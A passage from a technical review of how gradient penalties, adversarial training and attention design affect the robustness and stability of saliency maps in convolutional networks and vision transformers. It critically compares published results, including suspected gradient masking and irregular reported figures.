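Transferred attacks are easier to withstand, because a perturbation that works on one network may not work on another. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the penalty's strength based on accuracy under transferred attacks, which favours the method in that comparison. The method is weak against direct attacks, possibly because the penalty limits the gradient only at the training images. The gradient can be much larger a short distance away.

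In a pilot study, 11 participants judged images that an attacker had altered until a network predicted a chosen class. For digits altered to fool the network trained with the gradient penalty, participants agreed with the attacker's class 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that fooling the regularised network required changes that a person would also find meaningful. However, the differences in how often participants found the networks' mistakes unreasonable were not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and the study did not include an adversarially trained network. The evidence that the regularised network's gradients were easier to interpret consists of example pictures.

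Seven years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found much stronger support for the idea in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, some of which do not use gradients. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the network was 51.6% accurate, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. At 1/255, the gap between the penalty and adversarial training was less than half a percentage point. Training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training and used no perturbed images.

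The activation function explains much of the difference from earlier attempts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty and with adversarial training, using ReLU in one version and GELU, a smooth activation, in another.

| Training | Activation | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
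| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

Minimising the penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which jumps at every ReLU boundary. The ReLU network could not learn the task with a penalty this strong, whereas adversarial training worked almost equally well with both activations. Training with the penalty also required a low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. These requirements may help explain why direct gradient penalties worked in some earlier experiments and failed in others.

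The Swin network trained with the gradient penalty also made predictions nearly as robust as those of the adversarially trained one, although its gradients were less sparse. Both kinds of training penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, at least to first order, but the adversarially trained network had noticeably more gradient values close to zero, mainly in the green colour channel. Increasing the penalty on that channel did not help, and slightly reduced both accuracy and robustness.

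### Does the gradient's direction matter too?

A small gradient is not necessarily a clean one. Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, therefore controlled the gradient's direction as well as its size. Their method, interpretation regularisation, trains a network to match a given target map $I(x)$:

$$L(x) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla f(x), I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \, \|\nabla f(x)\|_2$$

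Here $f$ is the logit of the correct class. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the third penalises the gradient's length. The target maps came from a network that Noack and colleagues had trained adversarially against ℓ2 attacks. They computed some targets with the plain gradient and others with SmoothGrad, and set weak scores to zero.

To separate direction from length, they also tried targets that should carry little useful information. One set came from an ordinary network, and another was the robust network's maps with all the pixels shuffled. They compared these with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the size of the gradients of all the logits and ignores their direction. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step ℓ∞ attack.

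| Training | MNIST, budget 0.2 | CIFAR-10, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 60.6% | 32.3% |
| Target: shuffled maps | 54.4% | 29.2% |
| Target: ordinary network, plain gradient | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Target: ordinary network, SmoothGrad | 56.0% | 28.0% |
| Target: robust network, plain gradient | 64.0% | 39.9% |
| Target: robust network, SmoothGrad | 66.9% | 46.6% |
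| Adversarial training (source of the robust targets) | 73.0% | 59.4% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on a meaningful target. Shuffled maps produced 78% of the best targets' improvement over standard training on MNIST, and 62% on CIFAR-10. Shrinking the gradient probably accounts for most of the improvement. The gradient's direction accounts for the rest, which was 17 points on CIFAR-10.

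Two further results show that gradient length does not fully explain robustness. Networks with Jacobian regularisation had shorter gradients than those with robust targets, but were less robust. When Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels in the MNIST targets, from 10% to 100%, both gradient length and accuracy under attack fell, whereas accuracy should have risen if length alone mattered.

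It is less clear that the robust targets helped because they look clean. They also show which pixels a robust network relies on, so the new network may simply have learned from that network, its teacher. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients from the same teacher, and that the new network sometimes surpassed the teacher. On MNIST, under an attack with a budget of 0.25, the new network kept 41.2% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 32.1%. But this was an ℓ∞ attack, and the teacher had trained against ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 the teacher stayed well ahead. Noack and colleagues do not propose the method as a practical defence, since it first needs an adversarially trained network.

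Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used no teacher and instead trained a Swin transformer so that its class gradients pointed in the direction of the image's edges, which a simple filter can compute from the image. The penalty did not depend on the gradient's length, although training may still have reduced it. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 35.0% with a budget of 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. This is better evidence that the gradient's direction matters. It also shows that a clean-looking map does not guarantee robust predictions, because these maps followed the edges slightly more closely than those of the adversarially trained network, whose predictions were much more robust.

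Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) report the highest figures for small networks in *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense*. Their method, J-SIGR, penalises the gradients of all the outputs and also penalises the loss gradient at pixels with low saliency. It finds those pixels by computing the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passing it through a small additional network trained to make the gradient resemble a real image. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% accuracy on unperturbed images and 57.6% under a multi-step attack, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for adversarial training.

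Another of their tables lists the same network at 53.7% under the multi-step attack and 57.6% under a single-step attack. Using 53.7% instead of 57.6% reduces the lead over JARN, the next-best method in the comparison, from 5.8 points to 1.9. A network twice as wide scored 55.0% against one step and 55.1% against several, although several steps should do more damage.

The clearest warning sign is that accuracy stopped falling once the attack budget reached 0.5, and stayed above 45%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than chance, or 10%. The plateau probably means that the network masked its gradients and the attack stopped making progress, though Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that their defence is sound. By contrast, the accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' networks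 approached zero as the budget grew, as it should.

The claim that J-SIGR also makes the network easier to interpret relies on example pictures and a study with 11 participants. The participants agreed with the attacker's class for 20.2% of the digits altered to fool the J-SIGR network. The figures for the two comparison networks, 0.0% and 16.4%, are identical to those Ross and Doshi-Velez had published, so the comparison may combine results from two different groups of people.

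A better test would control the gradient's length and direction independently. It would use smooth activations and targets that do not come from a robust network, such as edges and shuffled edges, along with a group that has no target. It would also adjust the penalties until the gradients in each group had the same average length. Running AutoAttack with perturbation budgets large enough to reduce accuracy to chance would then show how much direction contributes to robustness. None of these four studies attacked the saliency maps themselves. Adding an attribution attack to the same experiment would show whether the gradients that make predictions robust also give stable maps.

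## Whether the findings hold for vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. For example, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps sparser and worsened their ROS, but they tested no transformers. Vision transformers differ in two relevant ways. They normally use GELU, a smooth activation function, so their gradients do not jump. Many people also explain them with attention maps, which are not computed from gradients.

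For gradient maps, the remedies mostly carry over to vision transformers. In the ReLU version of ViT-B/16 that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on Imagenette, a larger learning rate lowered the sensitivity of vanilla gradient maps from 0.11 to 0.07, and adversarial training and the gradient penalty both lowered it to 0.08. Training with GELU instead of ReLU also gave 0.07, so ordinary transformers, which use GELU, already have some of the benefit of smoother activations. A single high learning rate made training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier, compared with 0.001 for standard training.

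### Attention maps and their entropy

In each attention layer, every patch has a key vector $k_j$, and the token that summarises the image has a query vector $q$. The layer compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights with a softmax, where $d$ is the length of the vectors:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{Ent}(a) = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

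The attention weights add up to 1, and their entropy measures how spread out they are, so a sparse attention map has low entropy. The entropy is zero when one patch has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ patches have equal weight. For the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16, the maximum is about 5.28.

Proposition 2 of Mehrpanah and colleagues concerns the lowest entropy that a layer can reach, $E_{\min}$. For an original map $A$, they define the layer's sensitivity as the greatest distance to any map $B$ whose entropy is above that minimum:

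$$\text{sensitivity at } A \;=\; \max_{B \,:\; \text{Ent}(B) > E_{\min}} \|B - A\|_2$$

Raising the minimum entropy leaves an attacker fewer maps to choose from, so the greatest distance between two maps cannot increase. With two patches and no minimum, a map can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy must be at least 0.5, the most extreme maps are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart. At the maximum entropy of 0.69, the only possible map is (0.5, 0.5), so the distance is zero.

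Concentrated attention therefore leaves more room for the map to change. However, the proposition only limits how far any map could move. It includes no perturbation budget, so it cannot be used to work out how far a map moves when an attacker changes each pixel by 8/255. For example, a layer that always gives the centre patch all the weight has zero entropy and a perfectly stable map.

The proposition gives a reason to doubt that larger learning rates help attention maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhai and colleagues that the lowest attainable attention entropy falls roughly exponentially as the weights that compare queries with keys grow. Larger learning rates make those weights larger.

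### Softmax and kernelised attention

To test whether the softmax is responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained transformers with kernelised attention, which replaces the exponential with a product $\varphi(q) \cdot \varphi(k_j)$, where $\varphi$ is an activation function such as GELU, and skips the division that makes the weights add up to 1. The table shows sensitivity under attack for a ViT-B/16 on Imagenette (lower is better).

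| Attention | Training | Last layer | Mean of layers | Rollout | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Standard | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Softmax | Larger learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 5.03 |
| Softmax | Gradient penalty | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| Softmax | Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| Kernelised | Standard | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 4.66 |
| Kernelised | Larger learning rate | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 4.22 |
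| Kernelised | Gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 3.67 |
| Kernelised | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 4.69 |

With softmax attention, the larger learning rate and the gradient penalty made gradient maps more stable but rollout maps two to three times as sensitive. Adversarial training made both kinds of map more stable, but the resulting attention maps were almost uniform and so explain little. Their entropy was 5.27, equivalent to equal weights on about 194 of the 196 patches. The ordinary network's attention was nearly as flat, perhaps because Imagenette is too small to train a transformer well from scratch. Accuracy was only 67% on ten classes.

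With kernelised attention, the larger learning rate helped again, but the last-layer and rollout maps were still more sensitive than those of the ordinary softmax network. The improvement occurred with GELU but disappeared with other activation functions, including the very similar softplus. Mehrpanah and colleagues have no explanation for this yet.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory poorly. In a smaller transformer with softmax attention, average entropy was within 0.0001 of its maximum for every training method, yet last-layer sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The larger learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00, although it also lowered entropy slightly. Average entropy is therefore a poor predictor of how stable an attention map will be. This does not contradict Proposition 2, which concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, not its average on ordinary images.

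The attacks and the adversarial training were both weak. The attack had a radius of 1 on pixel values scaled to a standard deviation of 1. That is much shorter than the longest perturbation that a budget of 1/255 allows. On the same scale, the training budget on Imagenette was 0.001, which is less than a tenth of one step in a colour value.

### Eight architectures under random noise

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of convolutional networks and transformers. It applies 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks include a ResNet-50; a ViT-B/16, in which every patch can attend to every other; and a Swin-B, in which patches attend only to others in the same window. The paper measures stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map over a set of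 perturbations. The last column gives a Gini-style measure of sparsity.

| Map | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, Swin-B | Sparsity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.09 | not applicable | 0.13 |

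Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location in a feature map separately. The formula for those weights divides by a sum of second- and third-derivative terms. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every patch influences every other, these terms can nearly cancel, which makes the weights extremely large. In the Swin-B, where attention is local, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

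The score of 17.18 overstates the typical change. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was 18.1 but the median was only 2.03, and a single image scored 523. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels with scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the largest values must reflect more than a shift of importance between pixels. Plain Grad-CAM's mean on the ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation. The main results are means from a single random seed, and a few images dominate some of them.

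The perturbations were also random, with only three samples per image, so the benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker. Under Mehrpanah and colleagues' attack, the ViT-B/16's vanilla gradient maps were much steadier than the ResNet-50's, but in the benchmark they were more than three times as sensitive. The use of random perturbations may help explain this difference. The two studies also used different training and measures of change, so neither ranking is enough to determine which architecture has more stable maps.

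Attention rollout was the most stable method on the ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random point. Rollout maps also do not depend on the predicted class, so a change in the prediction does not by itself change the map.

Across the eight networks, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.69 between the sparsity of vanilla gradient maps and their sensitivity. Sparser maps therefore tended to be less stable, the opposite of what advocates of sparsity would expect. This is only a rough check, and it does not show that sparsity caused the instability, because the networks differ in many other ways and none was trained to have sparse maps.

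### Cleaning the image before explaining it

In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed a method for making any vision transformer "faithful" without retraining it. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and gives the result to the transformer. This process is meant to remove an attacker's perturbation as well. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results.

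They attacked images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then used each map to separate the object from its background and compared the result with human outlines. For transformer attribution, which combines gradients with relevance scores, the attack lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 80% to 73%, and denoising raised it to 77%. This confirmed the main experimental claim. Denoising also helped most other maps on the standard ViT, though often by only one to three percentage points.

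The results gave less support to the claim that the method works with any transformer and any map. On DeiT, a transformer of the same size with a different training recipe, denoising raised the score for transformer attribution from 68% to 79%. But it lowered the score for last-layer attention from 66% to 60%, and it did not help rollout or layer-wise relevance propagation. Denoising also lengthened the segmentation test from about one hour to ten, so Kurek and colleagues reject the claim that the method is efficient.

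They could not verify either of the two theorems they examined as originally stated. The first needed a strict inequality. The proof of the second relied on an undefined criterion, so they replaced part of it with an earlier result. Their corrected version also has an error. The proof requires the noise variance to exceed two thresholds, but the theorem requires it to be no greater than the larger one, a condition that zero noise would satisfy.

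In Hu and colleagues' main results table, most scores differ between methods by exactly 0.02, on every dataset and for every network, with two exceptions. Measured results are rarely so regular. Kurek and colleagues could not explain the pattern or obtain the current code, and their own scores for the comparison methods were often lower than the original ones.

Neither set of segmentation results shows that the maps resist an attribution attack. The attack targeted the prediction, and the score measured how well the map outlined the object, not how much the map changed. An attacker who knew about the denoising step could also design a perturbation that it would not remove.

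### Attacks and training on transformer maps in 2026

Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked the maps directly in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and maps that show how similar each image patch is to a description. In one example, the attack moved the map of a bench towards the ground while the prediction stayed "bench". Across three CLIP transformers on ImageNet, the overlap of the top patches before and after the attack (intersection divided by union) was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed the same. The attack limits how many pixel values change but not how far each one moves within the valid range, which makes the result hard to compare with attacks that have an ℓ∞ budget.

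Two other studies from 2026 trained transformers to be more robust, but neither used worst-case perturbations. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained on blurred and noisy images, though they call their method adversarial. Training on blurred images raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%, with little or no benefit on noisy ones. It also brought the entropy of attention on blurred images closer to that on the originals, but this is little evidence of how the network would respond to an attacker. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a penalty that makes attributions more consistent. The penalty raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 on a ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 on the larger ViT-L/16, and reduced accuracy slightly, but the visual comparisons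 were between an image and its mirror image.

The Swin network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is still the best hint that adversarial training makes transformer maps sparse, but they did not attack its maps. No published study appears to have trained a vision transformer adversarially with a standard budget, measured the sparsity of both its gradient and attention maps, and then run an attribution attack on them. Explicit sparsity penalties on transformers also seem untested against such attacks.
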